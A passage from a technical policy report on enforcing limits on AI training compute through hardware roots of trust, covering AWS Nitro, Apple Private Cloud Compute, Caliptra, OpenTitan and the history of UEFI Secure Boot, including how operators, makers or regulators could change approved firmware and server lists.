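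The proof and its models grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to about 330,000 at the 2026 launch. They cover the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, plan to extend it to the virtual interrupt controller and PCI device management. PCI connects Nitro cards to the main board, so the proof doesn't yet cover how the Engine handles that connection.

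The results also assume that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler translates the source code faithfully. *Isabelle/HOL*, an article on the proof software, explains that the results depend on a formal description of the Graviton5 processor. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs so that they can check whether the specifications describe what customers care about.

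This proof is about as good as evidence on software gets for a customer who shares a server with strangers. But the Engine runs on the main processor, while the network cards would enforce an approved list, and the proof doesn't cover their firmware. AWS could perhaps prove a similar theorem about a card, such as that it always drops data from servers not on its list, which would rule out many bugs. AWS would still write the list, and outsiders would still need evidence that the card was running the firmware version the proof covers.

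### Why protecting tenants doesn't bind AWS

Suppose a customer is allowed to train a model on at most 500 AWS servers, and every server's Nitro card holds the list of approved servers. The customer controls all the software on those 500 servers and wants to add a 501st.

1. The customer can't rewrite the cards' firmware, because the cards are separate computers and the Security Chip protects the server's firmware.
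2. The customer can't edit the list, because the Controller accepts changes only from AWS's control plane.
3. The customer can't swap a card or run a second cable, because the servers are in AWS's buildings. In the service terms of AWS (2026), EC2 customers give up any right of physical access.

The rule would probably hold. Outside researchers have also studied attacks from a customer's rented virtual machine. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) includes them in its threat model for enclaves, the isolated compartments that customers can create inside that machine.

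Now suppose the limit of 500 servers applies to a training run by Amazon itself.

1. AWS can add server 501 to the list with an ordinary command, without changing any code.
2. If the list is part of the firmware, AWS can write and sign a release that ignores it.
3. If something prevents AWS from installing that release, AWS can replace the cards or run a cable around them.
4. If a regulator asks for proof of compliance, the attestation report comes from hardware that AWS designed, and its signature leads back to an AWS certificate.

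AWS could do this without breaking any of Nitro's protections. Nobody would log in to a server or read a customer's memory, and every release would have a valid signature. All seven claims that NCC assessed could still be true.

The design is much more useful when AWS enforces rules on its customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large AI customers, verify what they are doing and cut them off if they break the rules. The companies already have billing records and basic data on hardware use. These would probably be enough to recognise a large training run and estimate how much computing power it used, so AWS could do much of this work without reading customer data. Checking what data a customer trained on would be harder, because it currently requires access to the customer's code and data.

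But the customer and the cloud company aren't always separate. Heim and colleagues point out that many leading AI companies either run large clouds or have partnerships with them, as Anthropic does with AWS. They want the rules to cover internal use too, so that a company can't avoid them by claiming to have no customer. In such a case, AWS would be both the enforcer and the company subject to the rules.

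### A rogue employee and a company decision

Nitro protects well against a single dishonest employee. An engineer who wanted to exempt server 501 would have to hide the change from at least two reviewers and get it through the automated checks, and couldn't take the signing key home or install the code by hand. According to Redford and Kuan, administrators use access passes that expire quickly and work only for specified machines, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. AWS also monitors the logs for suspicious activity.

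The review process resembles k-of-n approval, except that all the approvers work for the same company. If Amazon's management decided to exempt server 501, it could assign the work to a team, tell the reviewers the change was legitimate and send the release through the normal pipeline. Management could also change the pipeline's rules. The risk that employees might refuse or tell a journalist is a deterrent, but nothing in the hardware would stop them from complying.

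A government order to AWS would have much the same effect as a decision by management, which is why some customers want sovereign clouds. The seven claims would offer some protection against an order for a customer's data, because AWS would have to build a tool to extract it. The law on forcing AWS to build one is as unsettled as it is for NVIDIA. AWS would not need a new tool if a government ordered it to change an approved list or switch off a customer, because it can already do both.

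### Contract terms and outside audits

According to Wilson, AWS's restrictions on operator access are legally binding because they are written into its service terms. Customers could presumably sue if AWS broke them. A regulator isn't a party to those contracts, so it would need its own agreement or a licence that limited AWS to 500 servers, with penalties for breaking it.

The current terms give AWS a lot of freedom. AWS can install upgrades and fixes, and it promises reasonable efforts to give notice of scheduled maintenance but not of emergency maintenance. It can also remove customer content without warning if a government orders it to. AWS promises not to access a customer's customised version of an Amazon Nova model, except to provide the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Such exceptions are normal in commercial contracts, but a governance licence would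 have to be much stricter. It would also need a way to detect violations, because fines don't deter a company that expects its violations to go unnoticed.

An outside audit could provide some of this evidence if it went well beyond the NCC review. The auditors would have to inspect and rebuild the firmware, as with BlueField, and compare the result with the code on cards they chose at random. They would also need to test the hardware and count the servers. Ideally, the regulator would choose and pay the auditors.

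Even a thorough audit covers the system only as it was on the day of the visit, and AWS can update Nitro at any time. Frequent surprise visits would help. A requirement to keep every signed release and the complete signing log would also help, although AWS runs the pipeline that produces the log and could sign something outside that pipeline.

### A second signer and an outside verifier

A regulator or a neutral body could hold a second signing key, so that a Nitro card would accept new firmware only with both signatures. This would address the risk of AWS deciding alone to change the firmware, because its management can't order another organisation to sign. Some proposals for governance devices go further and require several states to approve any change to the rules.

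AWS designs the chips, so it could build this check into the permanent memory of future cards. A retrofit to existing cards would have the same weakness as one on BlueField. The second signer would need enough skilled staff to review the code quickly, since a delay of even a few days could leave a serious flaw unpatched across much of AWS's cloud. The list would need a second signature too, because the one on the firmware would achieve very little if the control plane could still add server 501 with an ordinary command.

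An outside verifier would leave signing to AWS and check what the cards were running. AWS already offers several forms of attestation, including NitroTPM, which it says lets customers show that their virtual machines have not been altered. These reports mainly cover the customer's software, but a regulator would need reports on AWS's firmware, along with fingerprints that someone outside AWS had calculated from the source code.

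Google has taken a small step in this direction. InfoQ (2026) reported that DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, provides independent attestation for Google's confidential computing services, in addition to Google's own checks. This helps if Google's verification service gives wrong results, whether by accident or by design, but it doesn't help much if the evidence is already false when it leaves the machine. A company that designs its own chips could keep copies of their private keys or build a few chips that report whatever the company chooses. Physical attacks published in 2025 also weakened attestation on server chips already on the market, which is a particular concern when the suspect owns the building.

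### A sealed enclosure

AWS has itself faced the problem of a hostile building owner, because its Outposts service places AWS's Nitro servers in customers' buildings. These servers have an additional device, the Nitro Security Key, that helps protect the encryption key for the Controller's storage. Under the service terms, customers may not modify or reverse-engineer the equipment, only certain people may access it, and it may contain tamper monitoring. For Outposts, AWS also withdraws any commitments that depend on its control of physical security.

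AWS doesn't rely on Nitro's standard protections alone when somebody else controls the building. A regulator that wanted to bind AWS would be in the same position, because its rule would run on machines in a building that AWS controls. The regulator could ask for similar measures, such as a sealed case around the card and its cables that shows whether anyone has opened it. Inspectors would have to check the seals, and they would need a legal right to enter because AWS tightly restricts physical access to its data centres (AWS, *Nitro System security in context*).

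Seals would make it risky for AWS to swap cards or add cables, but they would not stop AWS from sending a firmware update or a new list over the network. They would also slow maintenance, since a technician replacing a broken card would have to break a seal and account for it.

### A public log of permitted software

With a public log, a company can keep sole control of its signing key but can't use it in secret. The best-known example in AI is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system for running AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or another Apple device. It works roughly as follows:

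1. Apple records the fingerprint of each software release in a public log. Anyone can detect an attempt to remove or change an earlier entry.
2. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, it promised to do this within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update is available.
3. A server that wants to handle a request sends the user's device an attestation of its software.
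4. The device sends the user's data only if that software is in the log.

Apple could still sign software that leaked users' data, but the devices wouldn't send anything to it unless Apple had also put it in the log. Willison (2024) singled out this combination of enforcement and transparency as the most impressive part of the design. Apple also designed the system so that an attacker can't easily target a particular person, which makes it harder to hide an attack by limiting it to a few victims.

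In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where Google owns the machines and Apple approves the software, whereas AWS does both. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several additional protections. The transparency rules apply to everything from the firmware to the applications, including the software that hosts Apple's virtual machines. A second append-only record lists all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a dishonest chipmaker shouldn't be able to fake a report alone. Apple planned to phase in all the protections during a summer preview. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work at Google, wrote that the platform meets Apple's goals for security and transparency.

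Users still depend heavily on Apple, because it writes the phone software that checks the log. Someone also has to study the published releases, and a skilled programmer can hide a flaw that researchers miss for months. Still, signing a malicious release is much riskier for a company that knows outsiders will eventually see every release.

AWS could set up a similar log for Nitro firmware. But Private Cloud Compute relies on millions of phones that withhold data from unlisted software, which benefits their owners. In a training cluster, Amazon owns all 501 servers and has no reason to make them refuse one another. An outsider would have to withhold something the cluster needs. For example, a regulator might refuse to renew a licence unless every card produced proof that it was running firmware from the log. The regulator would also need a reliable record of the hardware, like the one Apple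 keeps for Google's machines, because AWS could otherwise leave server 501 out of its reports.

The log would have to cover the rules as well as the code, because AWS can change an approved list without touching the firmware. Each card could include a fingerprint of its current list in its attestation report, and AWS could enter the fingerprint of every new list in the log. The fingerprints would not reveal the cluster's layout to the public, but the regulator would see that a list had changed and could demand a copy. Researchers could read the published firmware to check that the cards were reporting the list they actually used.

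## Caliptra and OpenTitan: firmware signed by both maker and owner

A BlueField card needs only NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, and a Nitro card needs only Amazon's. Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open designs for a chip's root of trust, also give a key to the device's owner. On a Caliptra chip, the maker and the owner have to sign the same firmware, so neither can change it alone. The designers wanted the second signature to protect owners from their suppliers. A regulator might want one too, but a governance rule often has to bind the owner.

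### What Caliptra is

Caliptra is a security processor of less than a square millimetre that chipmakers build into larger chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it in 2022, according to Microsoft. They publish the specification through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for open data centre hardware. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, hosts the source code and announced version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

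Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design and firmware. The current specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, covers processors, GPUs, drives and network cards, including SmartNICs. It calls for chipmakers to use the published code unmodified, but a buyer still can't easily tell whether a finished chip contains the published circuit.

### The start-up check

When the chip powers up, code in Caliptra's permanent memory checks the firmware in roughly this order:

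1. The firmware file contains a list of the maker's keys. Caliptra computes the list's fingerprint and stops if it differs from the one in the fuses.
2. Caliptra checks that the maker's current key is on the list and that no fuse marks it as revoked.
3. It computes the fingerprint of the owner's keys in the file. If the fuses hold an owner fingerprint, the two must match.
4. It checks the maker's signature and then the owner's. Both signatures cover a table with a fingerprint for each piece of firmware.
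5. It compares each piece with the table.
6. It rejects the release if its security version is below the rollback counter.

Caliptra requires both signatures, but the owner's adds little protection until someone sets the owner's key. The maker burns a fingerprint of its own key into the fuses at the factory, while the owner's fuses stay blank until the device is in use. If they are still blank at start-up, Caliptra accepts whatever owner key comes with the firmware file, so anyone with a maker-signed release could generate a new key and sign as the owner. Caliptra keeps that key until the power goes off and requires it for any update in the meantime. It also includes the key's fingerprint in attestation reports, so a verifier who knows the correct key would notice a substitute.

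This check covers only Caliptra's own firmware. The code that enforced an approved list of servers would be in the network card's other firmware, and its protection depends on how the chipmaker uses Caliptra. In "passive" mode, Caliptra records fingerprints of the other firmware and leaves the rest of the chip to check them. In "subsystem" mode, Caliptra checks a signed list of fingerprints and lets each piece of firmware run only if its fingerprint matches the list. The maker's signature on this list is optional, so a product could let the owner alone approve the network code. A governance scheme would have to require both signatures on this list too.

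### Claiming a chip and giving it up

Fuses can't be erased, so they are a poor place for an owner's key if the owner might sell the device. Hillier and Zhang, two NVIDIA engineers, wrote an Open Compute Project standard that lets a device change owners. The owner installs a code key, used to check firmware signatures, and a lock key, used to control changes to the code key. Without a lock key, the code key is lost when the device powers off.

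Caliptra's version of this standard keeps the two keys in a record in ordinary flash storage. To stop anyone from altering the record, the chip seals it with a secret key:

K = KDF(S, n)

Here S is a secret unique to the chip, n is the number of ownership fuses burned so far, and KDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another. An odd n means the chip is locked to an owner. Locking a new chip raises n from 0 to 1, and unlocking it raises n to 2. The old record then fails the check because the chip no longer derives the key that sealed it, so nobody can bring back a former owner by restoring an old file. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* gives 256 fuses as the default, enough for 128 cycles of locking and unlocking.

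The first party to claim a device doesn't need the maker's permission. Hillier and Zhang chose this to keep deployment simple, and they accept the risk that an attacker could claim a device in transit. Owners are supposed to detect such a claim through attestation when the device arrives.

The maker can also keep a vendor recovery key, whose holder can order a chip to remove its owner if the chip's ownership record is missing or corrupt. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* calls this key the "highest privilege key in the system". It helps owners who have lost their lock key, but it also lets a maker and somebody with access to the device remove an owner without consent. A maker that leaves the recovery key's fuse blank gives up this power permanently.

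### Identities, revoked keys and past updates

The maker certifies each chip's identity at the factory. An owner can then have the chip burn fresh random data into its fuses, which gives it a second identity. A thief who copied the chip's original secret at the factory can't work out the new secret. This would make it harder to pass off another computer as server 12 on the approved list, as long as the regulator recorded the second identity when the server was installed.

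Caliptra also handles the theft of a maker's key better than BlueField, where NVIDIA can't replace the key fingerprint on cards it has already sold. The *Integrator's Guide* describes 16 slots for makers' key fingerprints, each covering several keys. To retire a key, the maker signs a new release with another key. Once the chip has started from that release, the new firmware burns a fuse that revokes the old key. The CHIPS Alliance was still developing the code that burns the fuse when it wrote the guide. The owner must also sign the new release, and if it refuses, the stolen key stays valid on its chips. An owner replaces its own code key with a command signed by the lock key.

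Like Nitro, Caliptra can update its firmware without a restart. It keeps a running fingerprint c of the firmware it has run. For each new release with fingerprint m, it replaces c with H(c, m), where H is a function whose output changes if any input changes. A chip that went from version A to B to C ends up with a different value from one that went straight from A to C, so a verifier with the update log can tell that B ran, even if it ran only between two inspections. A full restart clears the value, so a regulator would want an explanation for unexpected restarts.

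### Which chips contain Caliptra

Microsoft describes "broad adoption" of Caliptra since version 1.0. In Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon*, Google's Andrés Lagar-Cavilla says the company is building Caliptra into its own chips and working with suppliers to include it in processors, GPUs, DPUs and drives. Axiado names its TCU, a control and security chip for servers, as a product adopting Caliptra.

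Google's statement shows that DPUs are among the intended uses, but it doesn't identify a specific DPU. A regulator choosing a card would have to ask its maker whether it contains Caliptra, which mode it uses, and whether the owner's key is set. Even with Caliptra, a card could run network firmware that only one party had approved.

### How an OpenTitan chip changes owners

OpenTitan is an open design for a security chip, begun by Google. It divides authority by layer. The maker (the "silicon creator") signs the lowest layer of changeable code, and the owner signs the software above it. An owner has several keys: an owner key for its settings, an unlock key and an activate key for transfers, and application keys for its software. OpenTitan's draft protocol lets the current owner hand the chip to a named successor like this:

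1. The current owner signs an unlock command that contains the successor's public key and a random number from the chip, which prevents anyone from reusing an old command. The chip restarts and will now accept settings only from that successor.
2. The current owner delivers the chip.
3. The successor writes its own keys and settings to a spare page of memory, signs them, and restarts the chip, which checks them.
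4. The successor loads software signed with its application key into the unused half of the chip's storage, and the chip tries to start it. If the software isn't valid, the chip starts the old software and the successor can try again.
5. If the software works, the successor signs an activate command. The chip restarts, makes the new settings permanent and locks itself to its new owner.

The current owner can also unlock the chip for any successor, or use a similar procedure to replace its own keys. None of these transfers requires the maker's approval. An earlier specification, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, also let the maker endorse a new owner or fix a single owner for the life of the device.

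The maker keeps considerable power after the sale. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, only the maker can sign updates to ROM_EXT, the layer that processes ownership transfers and checks the owner's software against the owner's keys. A dishonest or coerced maker could sign a version that accepts somebody else's software. The maker also certifies the chip's original identity, which the chip uses to certify the identity it creates for each new owner, according to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*. If a failed transfer leaves the chip without an owner, the company that configured the chip for its product line has to recover it.

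On an OpenTitan chip, the owner can change its own software without the maker's signature, so it could rewrite the approved list if the list were in the owner's layer. The maker and owner would restrain each other only if both had to sign the code that enforces the list, as they can on a Caliptra chip.

### What an outside review of firmware establishes

An owner's signature is useful only if the owner knows what it is signing. Few owners can examine a supplier's firmware line by line, and the supplier may not want to show the code to every customer. The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) lets owners share an outside laboratory's review of the firmware.

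According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, the device maker chooses a reviewing laboratory from an approved list. The review begins with a threat model, which sets out the attacks the device should withstand, and the laboratory then examines the areas the programme specifies. IOActive (2026), one of the laboratories, gives the maker a confidential full report and signs a short one for publication. Its most demanding level of review covers physical attacks, including disturbing the chip or reading secrets from its power use. After the review, the Open Compute Project lists the device as approved. Later reviews can cover just the changes in a new release.

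The published report gives buyers evidence that a qualified outsider examined the firmware, which is much better than the maker's word. But NCC Group, another approved laboratory, calls a S.A.F.E. review "only an assurance that a review was performed with a common, standardized approach", so the device may still have serious flaws. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that a newer set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., gives laboratories specific criteria to test against, so that a report can confirm compliance.

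NCC Group (2023) did an early S.A.F.E. review of Caliptra for Microsoft and found flaws in the part that creates identities for other components on the chip. The review was valuable because it found them before the chips were in wide use. But the reviewers had an outdated specification for some of this work, so even a competent review may not match the final product.

For a list of approved servers, the laboratory could check that the firmware drops traffic from servers not on the list. The regulator would still need attestation to show that each card runs the reviewed release. It would also need to check the list, because the reviewed firmware would enforce even a list with more servers than allowed.

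### Two required signatures

Suppose the approved list of 500 servers is part of the firmware, and the card requires signatures from both the maker and the owner. There are four possibilities:

| Maker signs | Owner signs | Card accepts the update |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

Neither party can install an update without the other's signature. If a government ordered the maker to sign a release that copied the owner's traffic to an intelligence agency, the owner could refuse to sign it. A thief who stole the maker's key would also need the owner's signature. This protection assumes that the owner has set its key and that nobody can use the vendor recovery key to remove the owner's key.

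A blocked update leaves the old firmware running, so the party that prefers the current rule has an advantage. Keeping the list in a separate signed file would stop disputes about the limit from delaying security fixes.

The table does not protect a regulator if the maker and the owner agree to add server 501. They might well agree, since the owner is the maker's customer. When Google puts Caliptra in its own chips for its own servers, it can hold both keys.

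### Giving the regulator a key

The regulator could take the owner's place as the second signer. On a Caliptra card, this might need no new hardware if the owner's fuses were still blank, because the chip doesn't check whether the holder of the "owner" key owns the card. The regulator could install both the code key and the lock key before the card went into service. With only the lock key, the regulator could choose who signs as the owner, but that party could then approve firmware without the regulator's approval.

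The maker would also have to leave the vendor recovery fuse blank. Otherwise the operator could corrupt the ownership record, ask the maker to reset the card, and install its own key. Attestation would reveal the change, but only after the card had stopped enforcing the rule.

If the regulator signed in the owner's place, the maker and the regulator could approve a change over the operators' objections. They would probably resist this, because the regulator could block any firmware update, including those unrelated to the list. Operators would also lose their own protection against a dishonest maker.

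Adding the regulator as a third signer would preserve that protection, since an update would need all three signatures. The following table shows who could change a limit of 500 servers under each arrangement. The last row is a possible variation with different rules for removing and adding servers.

| Required signatures | Who can tighten the limit to 400 | Who can loosen it to 600 | Who can freeze it at 500 |
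|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and owner | The two together | The two together | Either one |
| Maker and regulator | The two together | The two together | Either one |
| Maker, owner and regulator | All three together | All three together | Any one |
| Regulator to remove servers, all three to add them | The regulator | All three together | Any one can stop loosening, but only the regulator can stop tightening |

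If the maker, owner and regulator must all sign, the regulator can stop the other two from loosening the rule, but the owner can also stop the regulator from tightening it. This could suit a fixed limit in a treaty, but it would suit a domestic regulator less well if the regulator expected to lower the limit as AI training became more efficient.

The variation in the last row would be fairly simple to program. The card would compare the new list with the old one and accept the regulator's signature alone if the new list added no servers. The firmware could limit how many servers one party may remove in a week, to keep the regulator, or a thief with its key, from stopping the whole cluster at once.

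In every row, an operator that runs its own servers could still keep the old firmware, so the regulator would need inspections or penalties to enforce a tighter limit.

### Fitting a third signer into a two-signer design

Caliptra's start-up check allows for two signers. Hillier and Zhang considered a third signature, for tenants, but left it out of the current version of their standard. A chipmaker could add one to its own copy of Caliptra, but would lose the right to use the Caliptra trademark, which requires an unmodified core. To change the shared design, a regulator would need support from the companies that run the project. The four founders form its technical committee and decide major issues by a three-quarters vote, according to slides from the CHIPS Alliance (2025).

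An easier option would be to let the owner and the regulator share control of the second key, which they could do with a signing service that produces the "owner" signature only when both have approved the release. The chip would still check only two signatures, but the maker, owner and regulator would all have approved the release. Hillier and Zhang suggest a signing service for agreements between owners and tenants, and according to OpenTitan, an owner could require several people to approve any use of its owner key. The service would have to be located where the owner couldn't seize it, and the regulator would have to be able to verify what it signed. Some governance proposals go further and require k-of-n approval by states.

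The owner's physical possession of the chip remains a problem. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* quotes Ron Minnich, a Google engineer, as saying "If you don't own your firmware, your firmware owns you". An owner with that worry has no reason to attack its own chip, but an owner subject to a regulator's limit does. Caliptra's threat model includes attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or measure its emissions, but excludes anyone who opens the chip's package. Hillier and Zhang leave all physical attacks out of their standard. If the second signature is meant to restrain the owner, the card needs the same seals and inspections as a Nitro card would.

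## UEFI Secure Boot: one company signs for an industry

The UEFI Secure Boot standard, which BlueField cards also follow, has let owners of PCs and most servers install their own keys for more than a decade. Few owners do. They keep the certificates that came with the machine, which nearly always include Microsoft's, so Microsoft signs start-up code for most of the industry, including its competitors. Designers of a governance scheme might want a similar arrangement for DPUs, with a single signer for cards from all makers.

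### How Microsoft became the signer

The UEFI Forum, a group of chip, computer and software companies, wrote the standard, which defines the lists of keys but doesn't specify whose keys go on them. Microsoft gained its position through Windows. To have a PC certified for Windows 8, released in 2012, a manufacturer had to ship it with Secure Boot switched on. Windows would then start only if the machine trusted Microsoft's certificate. According to the security company ESET, most manufacturers also install a separate Microsoft certificate for other companies' start-up code.

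A Linux distributor, which packages Linux into a complete operating system, therefore had to either persuade every manufacturer to add another certificate or get Microsoft's signature. Matthew Garrett, who worked on the plan for the Fedora distribution, explained in 2012 that there was no shared Linux key because running one securely would have cost millions of dollars and nobody had volunteered to do it.

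Many network cards carry a small program, called an option ROM, that the server's main processor runs at start-up. Microsoft signs these programs too, but it doesn't sign the firmware that runs on the card itself.

### Getting a Linux loader signed

Distributors update their start-up software often and don't want to ask Microsoft each time. They use a shim, a small program that starts first and then checks everything after it. A distributor gets one signed roughly like this:

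1. It builds the shim from the public source code and puts its own certificate inside.
2. It submits the build to a review team from the Linux community, with the names of people who will deal with future security problems.
3. The reviewers rebuild the shim and check that they get an identical file. They also examine any changes to the source code and the security of the program that the shim will load, usually GRUB 2.
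4. The distributor sends the approved shim to Microsoft, which signs it.

When the PC starts, it checks Microsoft's signature on the shim, and the shim checks the distributor's signature on GRUB 2 and the Linux kernel. The distributor can then release new versions of both without asking Microsoft to sign them.

Microsoft sets the conditions for signing. Its *Windows Certification Newsletter* (2013) said that manual reviews took about five business days and that Microsoft would not sign code under GPLv3, a free software licence, which excluded GRUB 2 itself. Microsoft's *UPDATED: UEFI Signing Requirements* lets the company refuse any submission at its discretion. Since October 2025, companies that submit code have also needed a yearly audit by a partner Microsoft approves, though *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* (Pratishtha, 2025) says the community's shim review normally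 counts instead.

Microsoft's record with its rivals is fairly good. It has signed Linux loaders for more than a decade, and in 2026 it signed some in less than a day. But a distributor that Microsoft rejected would have no other signer with comparable reach. In March 2013, the Spanish Linux association Hispalinux filed a competition complaint about Secure Boot with the European Commission.

### The dispute over owners' keys

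In 2011, critics worried that Windows 8 PCs would not run other operating systems. Mangefeste replied for Microsoft that September in *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*. He argued that malware which loads before the operating system can disable antivirus software, so a PC should run only signed code at that stage. He also wrote that "the customer is in control of their PC." Manufacturers could choose how customers managed the certificates, and a Samsung tablet that Microsoft had given to developers already let users turn Secure Boot off.

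The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for software that users can study and change, wanted a guarantee that owners could authorise other software on their machines. It used the term "Restricted Boot" for machines that prevented this. Sullivan (2012), in *Free Software Foundation recommendations for free operating system distributions considering Secure Boot*, objected to someone else choosing which software the owner could run. He accepted signature checks themselves, which an owner with the right keys could even use to keep Windows off a machine. He also expected people to avoid Linux if they had to turn off something called "Secure Boot" to try it. Over 31,000 people and 25 organisations had signed the FSF's statement by then.

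Microsoft's certification rules of December 2011 gave the FSF most of what it wanted on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. The rules, as quoted by Redmond Channel Partner (2012), required that a person physically at the machine be able to turn Secure Boot off, but did not allow software to do so. They also let owners add their own signatures through a "Custom Mode".

On Arm processors, then used mainly in phones and tablets, the rules prohibited both options. The Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to free software projects, concluded that an Arm device sold with Windows 8 would never run another operating system. Sullivan said the prohibition reversed Microsoft's earlier assurances and warned that the company might extend it to other machines.

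Microsoft declined to explain the Arm rule to Redmond Channel Partner. Its argument about malware applies equally to Arm devices and x86 PCs, so it can't explain the difference. Market share may be part of the explanation. Windows dominated x86 PCs and had almost no presence on Arm tablets, so locking out Linux on x86 would have carried a much greater risk under competition law. Sullivan's warning was partly right, because Microsoft told manufacturers in 2015 that the off switch would be optional on Windows 10 desktop PCs.

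A regulator that wanted to limit a company to 500 servers would face the same choice. Under the x86 rule, the company could walk up to its own machines and switch off the check. The Arm rule would prevent this, but then the company could not overrule a signer that made a mistake.

### The update that stopped Linux

Such a mistake happened in August 2024, when Microsoft tried to withdraw approval from old versions of GRUB 2.

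The original way to revoke a signed file is to add its fingerprint to the machine's forbidden list, dbx. But most machines have only about 32 kilobytes for the list, and the revocations for BootHole, a serious flaw found in the GRUB 2 boot loader in 2020, took up about 10 of them. Developers at Red Hat, a Linux company, therefore proposed SBAT, which sets a minimum version for each loader, much like rollback protection, so that one number can replace a long list of fingerprints.

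Microsoft raised the minimum through Windows Update on 13 August 2024. It meant to skip PCs that had Linux installed alongside Windows, but failed to detect some of them. On those machines, the shim failed its own check against the new minimum and did not start Linux. *The Boot War* (2026), a guide for Linux users, quotes the error message: "Verifying shim SBAT data failed: Security Policy Violation."

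Owners could reverse the revocation by turning off Secure Boot and clearing the new minimum, which let Linux start again. Microsoft removed the setting from its updates the next month, and a fuller fix followed in May 2025. The number of affected machines isn't publicly known.

Because owners could turn Secure Boot off, an option the FSF had fought for, this was a nuisance for most of them instead of a disaster. A DPU meant to restrain its owner couldn't have an off switch, because the owner would use it to evade the rule. If a regulator wrongly revoked the firmware on 500 cards, the whole cluster might stay down until the regulator reversed the revocation.

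### Loaders that nobody revoked

Microsoft has also revoked code too late. In February 2026, ESET reported 11 old shims that still had valid Microsoft signatures and that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot. They came from products such as Linux distributions, PC diagnostic tools and software from Finland's school examination board. An attacker could use one on any PC that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' code, even if the PC had never had the original product. Microsoft revoked the shims on 9 June 2026, nearly four months after the report.

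At least one of them dated from 2013, according to a press report quoted by Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026), which blamed Microsoft for failing to revoke them. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, described a wider failure in which the companies behind the products customised old versions of the shim and didn't update them when others found flaws in the original. Those companies probably deserve much of the blame for the flaws, but Microsoft manages the revocation list that most PCs use and had a record of what it had signed.

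Microsoft could have revoked the whole 2011 certificate, but every shim that depended on it would have stopped working. For this reason, the Debian Wiki (2026) strongly advises against revoking certificates. Because so many companies rely on one certificate, Microsoft has to find and block bad files individually.

Even a published revocation may not reach every machine. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, found that the UEFI Forum's copy of the forbidden list was missing some entries that were in Microsoft's copy. Machines whose manufacturers used the Forum's copy were exposed to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

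### Test keys in real products

Microsoft is the main signer, but it doesn't hold every key on a PC. The manufacturer installs the platform key, which controls changes to the other lists. AMI, which supplies firmware to manufacturers, provided sample platform keys for testing, with "DO NOT TRUST" in the certificate's name. Manufacturers were supposed to replace these keys before selling devices, but many didn't.

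In July 2024, the security firm Binarly, where Matrosov and Pagani work, announced that about 10% of the firmware it had examined was affected by a problem it called PKfail. TechSpot reported that the private half of one test key had been on the software-sharing site GitHub since 2022. An attacker with that key and administrator access to an affected machine could add a new approved signer and then run almost anything at start-up. Binarly's count of device models with test keys later rose to 972, about 490 of them with the leaked key. The firm needed no special access to find the problem, since the warning was in the certificate's name. Techzine pointed out that a public database of security flaws had included the problem since 2016.

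The forbidden list can't block a platform key, which ranks above it, so each affected machine needs a new key. Manufacturers can install one with a firmware update, and CERT/CC directed users to a replacement tool from Microsoft and its partners. New products improved quickly after the announcement, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among those released that year.

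### Stolen keys that still worked

In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and later published some of what it had stolen, including two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. They had expired in 2014 and 2018. Criminals used them to sign malware anyway, because Windows still accepted drivers signed with certain old certificates so that older hardware would keep working. (A driver is the software that lets an operating system use a device.)

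Microsoft could block the stolen certificates, but a complete block would also have stopped genuine NVIDIA drivers signed with them. Shortly after the leak, a Microsoft security executive advised administrators to restrict which NVIDIA drivers their machines would load, which protected organisations with the staff to do it. The certificates were for Windows software and were unrelated to the key for BlueField firmware, but NVIDIA would be an obvious target if governments came to rely on that key.

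The leak from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, was harder to repair. In April 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message attacked the company and then released 1.5 terabytes of its data. Matrosov and Pagani found the following keys in it:

- four private keys for Intel Boot Guard, affecting 116 MSI devices
- 27 keys for signing firmware images, affecting 57 products
- one Intel key for computer makers, affecting 14 devices from several manufacturers

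Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware before Secure Boot begins. Like BlueField, it compares the signer's key with a fingerprint in permanent fuses. MSI could use new keys in new models, but it could not make the 116 existing devices reject the stolen keys. Any genuine update for those devices still has to use a stolen key. Matrosov and Pagani were still finding leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025.

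MSI's leak was one of several. In October 2022, someone accidentally or deliberately posted Boot Guard keys on GitHub that affected products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In early 2025, two more Boot Guard keys appeared in an ordinary update package for Clevo devices.

A manufacturer can limit the damage from a leaked key by using more keys. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different platform keys in Lenovo's firmware and six in Acer's. A single leak would affect fewer of Lenovo's devices, but Lenovo has many more keys to track. Spare key slots like Caliptra's would also let existing devices retire a stolen key.

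### Replacing the 2011 certificates

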